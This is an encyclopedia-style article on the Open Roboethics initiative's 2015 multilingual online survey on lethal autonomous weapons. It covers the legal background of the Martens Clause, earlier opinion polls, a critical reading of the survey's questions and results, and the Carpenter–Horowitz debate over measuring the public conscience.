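# The Open Roboethics initiative's 2015 international survey on lethal autonomous weapons

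## Why researchers began polling the public on autonomous weapons, 2007 to early 2015

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS, or "autonomous weapon" for short) is a weapon that decides to use lethal force without requiring human intervention. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi), a volunteer think tank at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, surveyed the public in 14 languages about these weapons. About 1,000 people from 54 countries responded online, and most opposed autonomous weapons. The respondents chose to take part, so the results cannot be generalized to any wider population.

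By early 2015, researchers had been polling people on autonomous weapons for eight years. Interest grew after 2012, when human rights organisations began to argue for a ban and governments took up the question at the United Nations. Part of the case for a ban rests on a provision in the laws of war that refers to "the public conscience", and some academics took that phrase as a reason to survey public opinion.

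### The weapons and the talks in Geneva

The definition above comes from *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), the Open Roboethics initiative's report on the survey. ORi contrasted autonomous weapons with remotely operated weapons systems (ROWS), with which a person at a distance decides to use lethal force. The armed drones of 2015 were remotely operated. A Predator, an American drone that flew over Afghanistan, could navigate by itself to a set of coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany decided whether to release the missile.

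The US Department of Defense similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Neither definition specifies how much human involvement is enough. In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, ORi members Millar and Moon point out that engineers automate a weapon one function at a time, and it may be hard to tell at which step the human has lost control.

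Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons considered to injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The treaty had 118 states parties in November 2014, according to the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold back the rest. Amnesty International later complained that a minority of states had done this in November 2018.

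In 2013 the parties instructed their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces the mandate, which was to discuss questions about emerging technologies in the area, not to negotiate a treaty. The meeting, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, was the first between governments on the subject. *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that 87 countries took part. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, the main point of agreement was the need for "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions. Countries agreed less on how to define the weapons, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that France and the United States thought it premature to do so.

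Speakers also differed over whether existing law was enough. Matthew Waxman, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, told the Arms Control Association that many states considered it a robust framework. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that new legal concepts would be needed. The parties held a second meeting from 13 to 17 April 2015, with a mandate again limited to discussion, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

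Much of the pressure for these meetings came from outside government. In April 2013 Heyns called for a moratorium on the weapons, and civil society groups then urged the CCW parties to convene the experts. In the same month a coalition of non-governmental organisations publicly launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It seeks a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would outlaw autonomous weapons before armies field them and require human involvement in every decision to take a human life.

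### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

One of the campaigners' legal arguments goes back to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, where delegates disagreed about the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying force. The large military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, got the conference past the dispute with a declaration that now bears his name. It provided that, until a more complete code existed, people in cases the written rules did not cover would remain protected by principles of international law drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". The Martens Clause reappears in slightly different words in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977 and, as Ticehurst (1997) notes in *The Martens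 Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, the preamble of the CCW.

Lawyers have never agreed on what the clause does. Ticehurst illustrates the disagreement with states' submissions to the International Court of Justice for its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. Russia argued that the clause was redundant because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code of the laws of war. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, but held that any prohibition must then come from customary law. On that narrow reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law exists. Judge Shahabuddeen, in his dissent, found it difficult to see what norm the clause could lay down if it was only a reminder of other norms, and he treated humanity and the public conscience as sources of law in their own right. On a middle view, the clause helps to interpret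 existing treaties but cannot prohibit anything by itself. The court did not choose between these readings.

Only the broad reading gives public opinion much of a legal role, and even its supporters have to say what counts as evidence of the public conscience. Shahabuddeen looked to resolutions of the UN General Assembly. The Pacific state of Nauru pointed to declarations by people and institutions with expertise in the laws of war. Christopher Greenwood, a legal scholar, thought the idea of a public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law. None of them proposed using opinion polls, but Human Rights Watch, a member of the coalition, takes a wider view. It treats the opinions of both the public and governments as evidence, and has cited surveys for that reason.

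At the 2014 Geneva meeting, opponents of a ban replied that public opinion is fickle, divided and easily manipulated, and that it may rest on self-interest or on fears caused by hype. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who attended the meeting, described the exchange in an article for Good Authority. She argued that anyone who considers the public conscience relevant should measure it, and that whether it rests on moral principle can also be tested.

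Some opponents of autonomous weapons also have doubts about polling. Writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2017, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that the relevant public is global and that no reliable method exists for finding out what most of the world's people think. He added that answers shift with the wording of the question, few people know enough about weapons that hardly exist yet, and opinion can change quickly. He therefore distinguished "the conscience of the public", a sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusions of open and inclusive debate in which people must give one another reasons. If he is right, a survey can contribute to such a debate but cannot replace it.

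ORi's position was closer to Carpenter's. It acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about the Martens Clause, but held that under the clause the public should help shape law that does not yet exist. Millar and Moon added that if meaningful human control is to be the guiding concept for autonomous weapons, and if the Martens Clause applies to these weapons, then the definition of that control must be consistent with the public conscience. Their argument depends most on the second premise, which a government that reads the clause narrowly will reject.

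### Three early surveys

The earliest survey, reported in Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), asked what roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the general public would accept, and had little to do with a ban. It was part of a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army Research Office, that also included the design of an "artificial conscience", software meant to keep a military robot within the laws of war. The researchers recruited online and through mailing lists, conferences and the press. They received 517 responses, of which 430 were complete enough to use. The group was lopsided, as 54% had done robotics research, 89% were men, and 55% had grown up in the United States. The researchers described it as self-selected and treated most of their results as descriptive only.

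Moshkina and Arkin asked the same questions about a human soldier, a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot. Averaged over six military roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, 85% accepted the soldier, 73% the robot under a soldier's control and 51% the autonomous robot. Acceptance of the autonomous robot varied widely by role, with 85% accepting it for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control. When the question was explicitly about taking human life, acceptance fell to 68% for the soldier, 56% for the robot under a soldier's control and 33% for the autonomous robot, which 56% rejected. Only a quarter of the 116 respondents with no background in robotics, policy or the military accepted it.

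Millar and Moon later objected that respondents who had just answered questions about a human soldier might picture the robot as a kind of soldier. But Moshkina and Arkin had given half the respondents the questions in the reverse order. They tested only the roboticists' answers statistically, and in that group the order made no detectable difference.

A second study came from the University of British Columbia. In *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2012) used a web platform on which each respondent answered yes, no or neutral and then either wrote a reason or voted for someone else's. They recruited 300 English-speaking experts and lay people through academic email lists, blogs and Facebook groups. When asked whether remotely controlled Predators should carry lethal weapons in combat, 35% said yes and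 53% said no. When asked whether anyone should develop a fully autonomous armed version, 9% said yes and 81% said no. However, 66% of the same respondents approved of robots taking over some of the physical care of old people, so they were not hostile to robots in general.

The authors contrasted people's reasons for their answers about remote and autonomous drones. On remote drones, people tended to weigh practical costs and benefits, such as effectiveness in combat or the safety of soldiers. The same benefits would apply to an autonomous drone, but there people gave them little weight against the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. The counts support this only as a tendency. Of the reasons against autonomous Predators, 32% concerned responsibility when something goes wrong, 28% the unreliability of the technology, which is a practical objection, and 25% the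 principle itself. The principle also influenced answers about the remote drone, since the most common reason for accepting it, at 31% of the yes answers, was that a human still made the key decisions. All respondents were also asked about the remote drone first, which encouraged them to judge the autonomous one by comparison.

Carpenter's poll was the first of the three to address the Martens Clause directly. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch had published *Losing Humanity*, which cited the clause and stated that many people found the idea of such weapons shocking and unacceptable. Carpenter wanted to test whether the revulsion was that widespread, as she recalled in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans between 10 and 12 May 2013, matching the sample on age, race, income, party and several other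 characteristics, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. Its sampling was much the strongest of the early surveys, and it was the only one whose results could be generalized to a whole country.

Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, told respondents that drones have a human controller but that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions alone. Asked about the trend towards using these weapons in war, 55% of respondents were opposed (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. A second question described a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life, and 53% supported it, with 28% unsure.

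Critics had accused campaigners of using the term "killer robots" to frighten people, so Carpenter varied the wording at random. According to the university's release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), she found no significant difference in responses and concluded that people feared the removal of humans, not the label. The test was narrower than this conclusion suggests, because "killer robots" appeared only in the second question, as part of the Campaign's name. The question about the weapons themselves used either "robotic weapons" or "lethal robots".

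The release also reported that 73% of active-duty military respondents were opposed, more than in any other group. A national sample of 1,000 probably included few active-duty personnel, so this figure is much less certain than the overall one.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Supporters mostly wrote about protecting American troops. Opponents wrote that machines lack a moral conscience, that civilians would be at risk, and that a human should stay in the loop. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) shows that many of the undecided leaned towards caution. One of them had "no concrete opinion" but thought the weapons dangerous enough with a human controller. Carpenter presented the results at a side event of the 2014 Geneva meeting, as a consultant to Article 36, an organisation in the Campaign's coalition.

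### What was missing

AJung Moon, lead author of the 2012 study, co-founded ORi that year while a graduate student in mechanical engineering. The University of British Columbia hosts ORi, whose members are volunteers from several disciplines and countries. The group's stated aim is to help people with a stake in robotics and artificial intelligence understand and influence the role of these technologies in society. Machiel Van der Loos, who co-wrote the 2012 study, helped design and supervise the 2015 survey. ORi drew the survey's lists of reasons for and against the weapons from the earlier respondents' answers.

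ORi complained, with some justification, that most existing polls had reached only English-speaking people, often in the United States. Carpenter's respondents were all American. She had written on Duck of Minerva that the drafters of the Martens Clause probably had global opinion in mind, so her study would be most useful if others repeated it elsewhere. Moon and her co-authors had listed the lack of non-English speakers as a limitation of their own work. The 2007 survey was more international, with 45% of its respondents raised outside the United States, but more than half of them were roboticists. The Pew Research Center had polled people in twenty countries in 2013, but only about American strikes with remotely operated drones.

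The 2007 survey of roboticists had already given some reason to think that nationality mattered. Respondents from the United States were more willing than the others to let soldiers or robots take human life. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree that it is acceptable) to 5 (strongly disagree), the Americans averaged 2.4 and the rest 3.3, and the gap held for autonomous robots as well. Roboticists are not typical of the public, but the difference was large enough to make American opinion a doubtful guide to opinion elsewhere. By early 2015 states had met twice in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which could be used in any country, but nobody had yet reported a systematic survey of opinion on them across countries and languages.

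## What the 2015 survey asked and what it found

The survey was online by 10 April 2015, three days before the second Geneva meeting opened. In an article published that day on the robotics news site Robohub, *Should robots make life/death decisions?* (2015), ORi asked readers to fill in the survey and share it. It was then available in English, French and Spanish, with more languages to follow. ORi quoted the Martens Clause and told readers that it would present the public's views at the meeting, so people who reached the survey through the article knew its subject and how ORi hoped to use the answers.

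When the Open Roboethics initiative (ORi) published its results on 9 November, the survey was available in Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Korean, Norwegian, Persian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, and both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. ORi counted these as 14 languages, treating the two ways of writing Chinese as separate languages. It overstated the list's coverage by describing it as "including all major spoken languages". The list omits Hindi, Bengali and Japanese, which together have well over half a billion native speakers, but includes Norwegian, which has about five million. Some twenty volunteers worked on the translations, and the choice of languages probably depended more on who offered to help than on how many people speak each one.

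The survey had six main questions, all multiple choice, and four demographic ones. ORi repeated the definitions with every main question to avoid confusion between the two kinds of weapon. It also randomized the order of questions 1 and 2, and of questions 4 and 5.

The survey's description of an autonomous weapon still varied a little. Under ORi's definition, such a weapon does not *require* human intervention, so it could have a supervisor able to call off an attack. Questions 1 and 2 described a weapon that decides "without human input", and question 6 described one that decides "without human operator". A respondent who would accept a supervised weapon but not an unsupervised one could reasonably have answered these questions in different ways.

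### The respondents

The survey had 1,002 respondents, of whom 915 answered all six main questions. Their average age was 34. Among those who finished, 11% had served in the military and 44% had a family member who had. ORi's report has no figures for gender or education.

The largest groups came from the United States (203), Canada (167), South Korea (100), Mexico (63) and the United Kingdom (50). These five countries supplied 583 people, and the other 49 supplied about 419, or fewer than nine each on average. If no other country had more than 50, as the report implies, then China and India, with over a third of the world's population, together supplied at most a tenth of the sample. The Open Roboethics initiative acknowledged in its *2015 Report* (2015), a web page announcing the results, that it had not collected representative numbers from all 54 countries. Robohub's *Global majority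 want autonomous weapons banned* (2015) includes the same admission, although its headline refers to a global majority.

More responses from the smaller countries would not have solved the problem, because people chose whether to take part. A margin of error measures how far a random sample is likely to differ from its population by chance, and the calculation assumes that each member of the population had a known probability of selection. For a percentage *p* from *n* randomly selected people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 67% of 957 people, one of ORi's main results, this comes to three percentage points, but the figure would be meaningless here because nobody knows how likely any given person was to see the link and follow it. ORi rightly did not report a margin of error. A larger sample would make the margin smaller without reducing the error caused by who decided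 to answer.

Baker and colleagues (2010), in *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, reviewed the evidence on volunteer samples for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. They found no generally accepted theoretical basis for projecting results from volunteer panels to the general population, and they thought self-selection was likely to matter more when people learn the topic in advance. An open link provides an even weaker basis than a panel, because panel companies know something about their members and can balance a sample by age, sex or region. ORi's report describes no weighting and no check against people answering twice.

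Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the association's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The association's code allows other measures of precision only if researchers explain the statistical model behind them. Carpenter's poll also used an online panel of volunteers, but YouGov's matching gave it such a model, which ORi's survey lacked.

It is also hard to tell which way self-selection biased ORi's results. Baker and colleagues note that members of volunteer panels may be keener on technology than the general population. Readers of a robotics site probably are too, which could have made them more tolerant of autonomous weapons. But an appeal about whether robots should make life and death decisions may attract people who already object to the idea.

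### Preferences and reasons

The main results were as follows.

| Question (shortened) | Answers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If your country goes to war, would you support its using autonomous over remotely operated weapons? | 1,000 | 71% no |
| 2. Would you rather be under attack by autonomous than by remotely operated weapons? | 1,002 | 60% no, would rather face remotely operated ones |
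| 3. If certain types are to be banned, which should be? | 957 | 67% all types, 14% none |
| 4. What is the main reason for supporting autonomous weapons? | 923 | 32% no valid reason, 18% protecting troops from physical harm |
| 5. What is the main reason for rejecting them? | 924 | 34% humans should always make life/death decisions |
| 6. Should they be developed or used? | 915 | 56% neither |

ORi reported from the first question that 71% would rather their country use remotely operated weapons when waging war. The answer people ticked was weaker, stating only that they would not support the use of autonomous weapons *over* remotely operated ones. Someone who objects to both could agree with that. Such people may not be rare, since most respondents to the 2012 study opposed arming even remotely operated drones. The university's press release, UBC News' *Most people want fully autonomous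 weapons banned* (2015), presented the 71% as what people would prefer "if pressed to make a choice". But question 1 did not force a choice, because respondents could also answer that they were indifferent or not sure.

Question 2 gives better evidence of a preference, because respondents who answered "no" were explicitly saying they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons. The NZ Herald reported that 11% would rather face autonomous ones, and the remaining 29% were indifferent or unsure, compared with at most 21% on question 1. Respondents were therefore somewhat less concerned about who made the decision when they imagined themselves as the targets, though ORi did not ask them why.

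For questions 4 and 5, ORi offered reasons drawn from the 2012 study. The reasons for supporting autonomous weapons were that they cost less, make more ethical decisions than humans, protect troops from physical harm, protect troops from psychological harm, and lead to useful civilian technology. Protection from physical harm was the most popular of the five, according to AJung Moon's statement to UN delegates, printed in Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015). However, more people answered that there was no valid reason.

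The wording of that last answer may have made it more popular. It said there were no valid reasons for developing and using autonomous weapons "over ROWS", meaning remotely operated weapons, which already keep their operators out of danger. A respondent who cared a great deal about the safety of troops could therefore consistently choose it. Respondents could also choose a reason for the weapons without supporting them. About 61% picked one of the five reasons, and 56% later answered that nobody should develop or use the weapons, so at least one respondent in six did both.

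The most common reason for rejecting autonomous weapons, by a clear margin, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Millar and Moon give the option's full wording, which explained that it is wrong for machines to make the decision. Still, 54% of respondents chose one of the four other objections: the technology might fall into the wrong hands, responsibility would be unclear when things go wrong, the technology would be unreliable, or the weapons would take more lives than they save. Better engineering or clearer law could in theory answer some of these, but not the objection on principle. Only 5% saw no valid reason for rejecting autonomous weapons, while 32% saw none for supporting them.

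### Support for a ban

The most quoted result, that 67% wanted all autonomous weapons banned, comes from Question 3. It began "If certain types of LAWS are to be internationally banned" and asked which type people felt most strongly should be. They could choose air, sea, land, all of these or none. The question did not ask whether there should be a ban. ORi wanted to know whether opinion differed between types of weapon, and described the question as only an "implicit measure" of general support or rejection. ORi's summary later left out the condition, as did UBC News, which reported that 67% said the weapons "should be banned across the planet".

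The condition may well have raised the figure. Respondents with no firm view on a ban, asked to suppose that one was coming, could have found it simplest to include every type, and the question had no "not sure" option. But the figure may also have missed some support. The question asked which type respondents felt most strongly about, so the 19% who picked a single type could include people who wanted every type banned.

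ORi also chose unfortunate examples for the answers, illustrating land weapons with "infantry" and air weapons with "drones, fighter pilots", although infantry and pilots are people. Millar and Moon objected that the 2007 survey might lead people to picture robots as soldiers, but they did not apply this objection to ORi's question.

Question 6 asked more directly whether anyone should develop or use autonomous weapons, and 56% chose the answer that rejected both. The drop from 67% at question 3 is not due to people leaving the survey. About 641 people chose to ban all types at question 3, and about 512 rejected development and use at question 6, but only 42 people answered question 3 and not question 6. Even allowing for rounding, at least 75 people chose a ban on all types and then something other than outright rejection. Question 6 offered two intermediate positions that question 3 did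 not.

The 56% is the better measure of opposition to the weapons. It does not measure support for a treaty, because question 6 did not mention one, and a person may want their own government to refrain without wanting an international ban. Carpenter had asked about a treaty directly, but ORi never did.

### Offensive and defensive use

ORi also reported that 85% of respondents were against using autonomous weapons for offensive purposes. None of the six questions was about offensive use alone, and the figure appears to be the sum of three answers to question 6. In that question, 56% rejected the weapons altogether, and another 29% either approved of them for defence only or said that countries should develop them but never use them. Of the rest, 10% approved of them for both offence and defence, and 5% answered "Other".

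The sum fairly counts the people whose answers ruled out offensive use, but not all of them opposed autonomous weapons, since some would let an army use them in defence. One of the two intermediate answers received 18% and the other 11%. Together with the 10% who approved of both uses, between 21% and 28% of respondents accepted autonomous weapons for defence.

Most respondents also opposed defensive use. Adding those who would develop the weapons but never use them to the 56% who opposed both development and use puts the share against any use between 67% and 74%. ORi did not publish this figure, although it is a stricter test of opposition than the 85% who opposed offensive use. Governments usually justify their weapons as defensive, so a rule against offensive use alone would still let them use the weapons in many cases.

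How much room would depend on what "defence" means, and the survey did not define it. Some respondents may have pictured a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and others an army fighting off an invasion. Question 1 does not clarify the meaning, because it asked only about a country that "goes to war against another country". ORi described this as the perspective of an aggressor, but a country may also go to war because another has attacked it.

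### Question order

Everyone who reached question 6 had just gone through the lists of reasons in questions 4 and 5. ORi intended this, to see whether considering the arguments changed people's opinions. But it could not measure a change because it had not also asked question 6 before the lists. The closest earlier question, question 3, had different wording and different answers, so the fall from 67% to 56% could reflect changed opinions or just the differences between the two questions.

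Millar and Moon, who both worked on the survey, later acknowledged that the reasons were value-laden and might have affected the answers to question 6, and that questions 4 and 5 should ideally have come last. They had asked questions 1 and 2 first so that the reasons would not influence those answers. They explained that they had taken the options from arguments in the literature because an open-ended question, which would have let people give reasons in their own words, was impractical in so many languages. This is a good explanation for using lists but not for where they were placed, since ORi could have translated the same lists and put them at the end.

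The effect may have been small. Each list had five reasons and an option for people who thought none of them valid, and the lists appeared in random order, so neither side's reasons always came last. ORi could have tested for an effect by comparing people who saw the reasons for rejection last with people who saw the reasons for support last, but it did not publish such a comparison.

### The raw data

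The data needed for such checks is now hard to find. In 2015 ORi invited readers to explore the full results on its website and filter them by country and other variables. A stored copy of ORi's *Interactive Web Report* (2015) contains an introductory paragraph and leftover placeholder text from a website template, but no charts, translations or results by country. The summary report gives the number of respondents for the five largest countries, but not how they answered.

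Without the country data, nobody can check whether the 100 South Koreans agreed with the 203 Americans, or whether people with military service differed from the rest. Nor can anyone reweight the answers so that Canada counts for less and the smaller groups for more. The published totals also don't show that opposition was international. About 512 people rejected autonomous weapons at question 6, and they could all have come from the five countries with the most respondents, which had 583 between them.

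## How the results were used and disputed, 2015 to 2016

ORi first presented its survey at the experts' meeting in Geneva in April 2015, while it was still looking for people to answer it.

### The April 2015 meeting

AJung Moon spoke on 14 April at a lunchtime event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside the official sessions. The invitation, *Listen to the dictates of the public conscience*, gives her topic as opinion surveys and other evidence on "whether autonomous weapons are ethically acceptable now or in the future". The organisers had already taken a position, since the event was subtitled "Why fully autonomous weapons are ethically unacceptable".

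ORi probably had little data by then, four days after its appeal for respondents on Robohub. It released no response count or percentages until November, so outsiders could not tell how many people had answered or from which countries.

The Martens Clause came up often that week. In *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's account of the meeting, Wareham (2015) records that Russia called the clause an integral part of customary international law. Greece could think of no other legal principle that would turn ethical unease about the weapons into a rule, but doubted that the clause was enough. Evidence about public opinion was therefore relevant to a debate among some governments.

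On 16 April Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, presented his own survey to the meeting. Unlike Moon, he was on the official programme, as one of three invited speakers on international security. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he was an adjunct fellow, later released his slides as *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). Horowitz had found less opposition than earlier polls, which he attributed to the additional context in his questions.

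Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had spoken alongside Moon two days before, replied for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the Campaign. In *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*, Asaro (2015) pointed out that ORi's survey gave respondents more context than Horowitz's by comparing autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones and distinguishing offensive from defensive use. He therefore thought Horowitz's questions had mixed up people's wish to protect troops with their opinion of autonomous weapons.

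This criticism of Horowitz was reasonable, but ORi's survey was weak evidence for it. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and ORi's respondents had selected themselves. Asaro complained that he could not explain the difference in results without the details of Horowitz's method, but he gave no sample size or percentages for ORi's survey. He also told delegates that "overwhelming majorities of multiple nations" rejected the weapons mainly because it was wrong for machines to make life and death decisions. Early respondents may have answered that way, but only 34% chose this reason in the results ORi published in November.

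Asaro also assumed that Horowitz was comparing his results with ORi's, although Horowitz's published work takes Carpenter's 2013 poll as its starting point. Both agreed that public opinion is not the same as the public conscience. Asaro ended by advising delegates to consult legal and ethical experts and their own consciences as well as polls.

### Horowitz's experiment

In February 2016, Horowitz published research based on two surveys from 2015 in the journal *Research & Politics*. In his baseline question, he introduced the weapons much as Carpenter had and asked whether respondents would approve of the United States developing them.

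Other versions added a scenario to the same question. Millar and Moon list four scenarios for the first of the two surveys, one for each combination of purpose (protection or attack) and performance (more effective than other options, or not more effective). In one, the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases from attack more effectively than the alternatives. Because only the scenario varied, Horowitz could attribute a difference in answers between versions to the scenario.

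According to Carpenter's article on Duck of Minerva, 48% of respondents to the baseline version of Horowitz's survey opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. In her own poll, 55% had been opposed and 26% in favour. Horowitz asked about developing the weapons, while Carpenter asked about the trend towards using them in war. He also used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, whereas YouGov had matched her sample to the population. Because of these differences, the gap between the results does not show that Americans had become more supportive of autonomous weapons.

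Support rose when the scenarios made the weapons seem more necessary, but it is less clear how far opposition fell. Carpenter wrote that 50% of respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. She did not say which scenario this figure came from, and it is slightly higher than the 48% who were opposed, strongly or not, in the baseline version, so it is a poor measure of how much the scenarios changed people's minds.

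Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons in the News* (2016) described his paper as showing "a need for modesty" in claims about public opinion. He thought it was too early to argue that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

### Carpenter's objections and Horowitz's reply

Carpenter accepted that Horowitz's scenarios had moved opinion but was not surprised, because leading questions usually do. When she was planning her own poll, YouGov had advised her not to prompt respondents if she wanted to know their baseline opinion. She argued that the context should come from people's explanations of their answers, not from the question.

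She also objected that every scenario favoured the weapons. None described a weapon that malfunctioned, killed civilians or made war more likely, although respondents to her 2013 poll had raised such fears. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had presented only those dangers.

Carpenter cited research on nuclear weapons to show how much the choice of scenario can matter. Horowitz had modelled his work on a study of whether Americans would approve of a nuclear strike in certain circumstances. Carpenter wrote that its researchers had not measured the effect of civilian deaths, and that a later study found such deaths made a great difference. A reader pointed out in the comments that one of the original study's scenarios had specified 25,000 civilian deaths from a nuclear strike and 100 from a conventional one, and that 52% of subjects were still willing to approve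 the nuclear strike. The correction weakens her example but not her complaint about Horowitz's scenarios, which mentioned no civilian deaths.

Her main objection was that Horowitz had measured when people would set aside a moral view for practical reasons, not conscience itself. Setting a view aside does not show that someone lacks it. She compared this with asking people whether they would support torture to stop a ticking bomb, assuming torture works. Some will say yes, but a rule against torture exists partly to resist that kind of pressure.

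Horowitz replied on the same site a week later that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so many of their answers may not reflect settled opinions, and that politicians and campaigners will influence what they come to think. His experiment tested how one likely set of arguments would affect their views. He denied that it was biased, pointing out that he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other options. He had left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had already found that most people were opposed, and he wanted to know whether anything would reduce that opposition. He expected unfavourable scenarios to increase it.

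This defends the experiment well, but not everything Horowitz concluded from it. The experiment shows that favourable information can raise support. In a real debate people would also hear about the risks, and Horowitz did not test what they would think after hearing both sides. The description "no more effective" is also at most neutral, so his scenarios did lean in one direction, even if he had a reason for it.

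Carpenter could say that opinion was split but the public conscience favoured caution partly because she counted concern for civilians as moral and a wish to protect one's own troops as pragmatic. But many people would regard saving soldiers' lives as a moral reason. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of his reply, Horowitz noted that the Martens Clause does not rule out moral judgements that weigh costs and benefits.

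In the comments, Carpenter said she had no objection to survey experiments in general, but she still thought Horowitz had asked people "to turn their consciences off". They agreed that polls of Americans were not enough. Carpenter wanted global data, and Horowitz called for "more representative surveys outside the United States", building on ORi's work. He also wanted surveys to compare autonomous weapons with other weapons, because people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. ORi had partly done this by asking whether people would rather face remotely operated weapons, a question Carpenter's poll did not include.

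### Questions about a weapon and questions about its use

ORi's own contribution to this argument came from Moon and Jason Millar, its chief ethics analyst, in the spring of 2016. Millar and Moon argued that polls often measure what people think of a weapon's purpose instead of what they think of the weapon. They called a question "application-specific" if it named a use, such as guarding against terrorism. To show the problem, they asked readers to imagine this question:

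> Should your government develop and use phased cyclotrons to guard against terrorism?

People who don't know what a phased cyclotron is can still answer the question, because they have a view on terrorism. If the question named autonomous weapons instead, they could answer from that same view, without thinking about autonomy. If the purpose were killing terrorists' relatives, most would presumably reject any weapon.

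Millar and Moon found several examples of this in polls about drones. In 2012 the Washington Post and ABC News asked Americans about using drones against terrorist suspects overseas, and the Post reported the result under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones". They suggested that a more accurate headline would have said that the public loved eliminating terrorist suspects. They made the same criticism of Horowitz's scenarios, because many weapons can protect troops.

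They did not object to scenarios about uses distinctive of autonomous weapons, such as finding and killing a target without direct human intervention, because a question about such a use would still be about autonomy. They also defended part of Horowitz's design against Carpenter. They argued that information that autonomous weapons work better than every alternative distinguishes these weapons from others and may be morally relevant to people who judge actions by their consequences.

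Millar and Moon drew part of their case from moral psychology. In one experiment, people who had watched a video of a bully beating a teenager then recommended harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. In another, people sitting at a dirty table judged wrongdoing more severely than people at a clean one. Millar and Moon inferred that mentioning terrorists or soldiers in danger might make respondents angry and more willing to approve of any weapon that could strike back.

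Millar and Moon also worried about questions that encourage people to think of robots as human. In a study by Kate Darling, people hesitated longer before hitting a small robot with a mallet if they had first heard a story about it. A question that describes a weapon as a guardian or protector might also create sympathy for it. Millar and Moon admitted that nobody had yet shown these effects distort polls about weapons. Carpenter's test of the phrase "killer robots" had found no difference, although they thought her change of wording was perhaps too slight to produce one.

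The argument supports ORi's design in one important respect. The survey's first two questions asked people to compare autonomous with remotely operated weapons in the same situation. A person's feelings about war should affect both sides of the comparison, so a preference is more likely to reflect who makes the decision to kill. Each question also came with a definition, which Millar and Moon considered essential when a question doesn't specify a use, because respondents might otherwise picture the Terminator.

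Moon had led the design of the survey and Millar the analysis of its data, so they were judging their own work. They concluded that the first two questions contained "no obvious moral psychological biasing traps". This is generous by their own standards, because the second question asks people to imagine an attack on their country, which could provoke fear or anger. Millar and Moon also warned against describing robots as "decision-makers", but ORi itself had defined an autonomous weapon as a system that "makes the decision to use lethal force". Carpenter and Horowitz used such language too, and it is hard to define an autonomous weapon without it. Millar and Moon were more critical of the lists of reasons in the later questions.

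Even if Millar and Moon's theory is right, Horowitz could reply that governments buy weapons for particular purposes, and that somebody who opposes autonomous weapons in general may accept one that defends a ship. Millar and Moon agreed that application-specific questions are useful for studying such cases, but disagreed with Horowitz about whether the answers tell us anything about autonomous weapons as a class. An experiment could have tested this by asking one group about an autonomous weapon that protects a ship and another group about a remotely operated one. Horowitz's experiment varied the scenario but not the type of weapon, so it could not show how much autonomy mattered to people within a scenario.

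Asaro was the discussant when Millar and Moon presented the paper on 1 April 2016, according to the University of Miami's *Jason Millar and AJung Moon on 'How to Engage the Public'*. He had made the same argument more briefly in Geneva a year earlier.

### The November 2015 release

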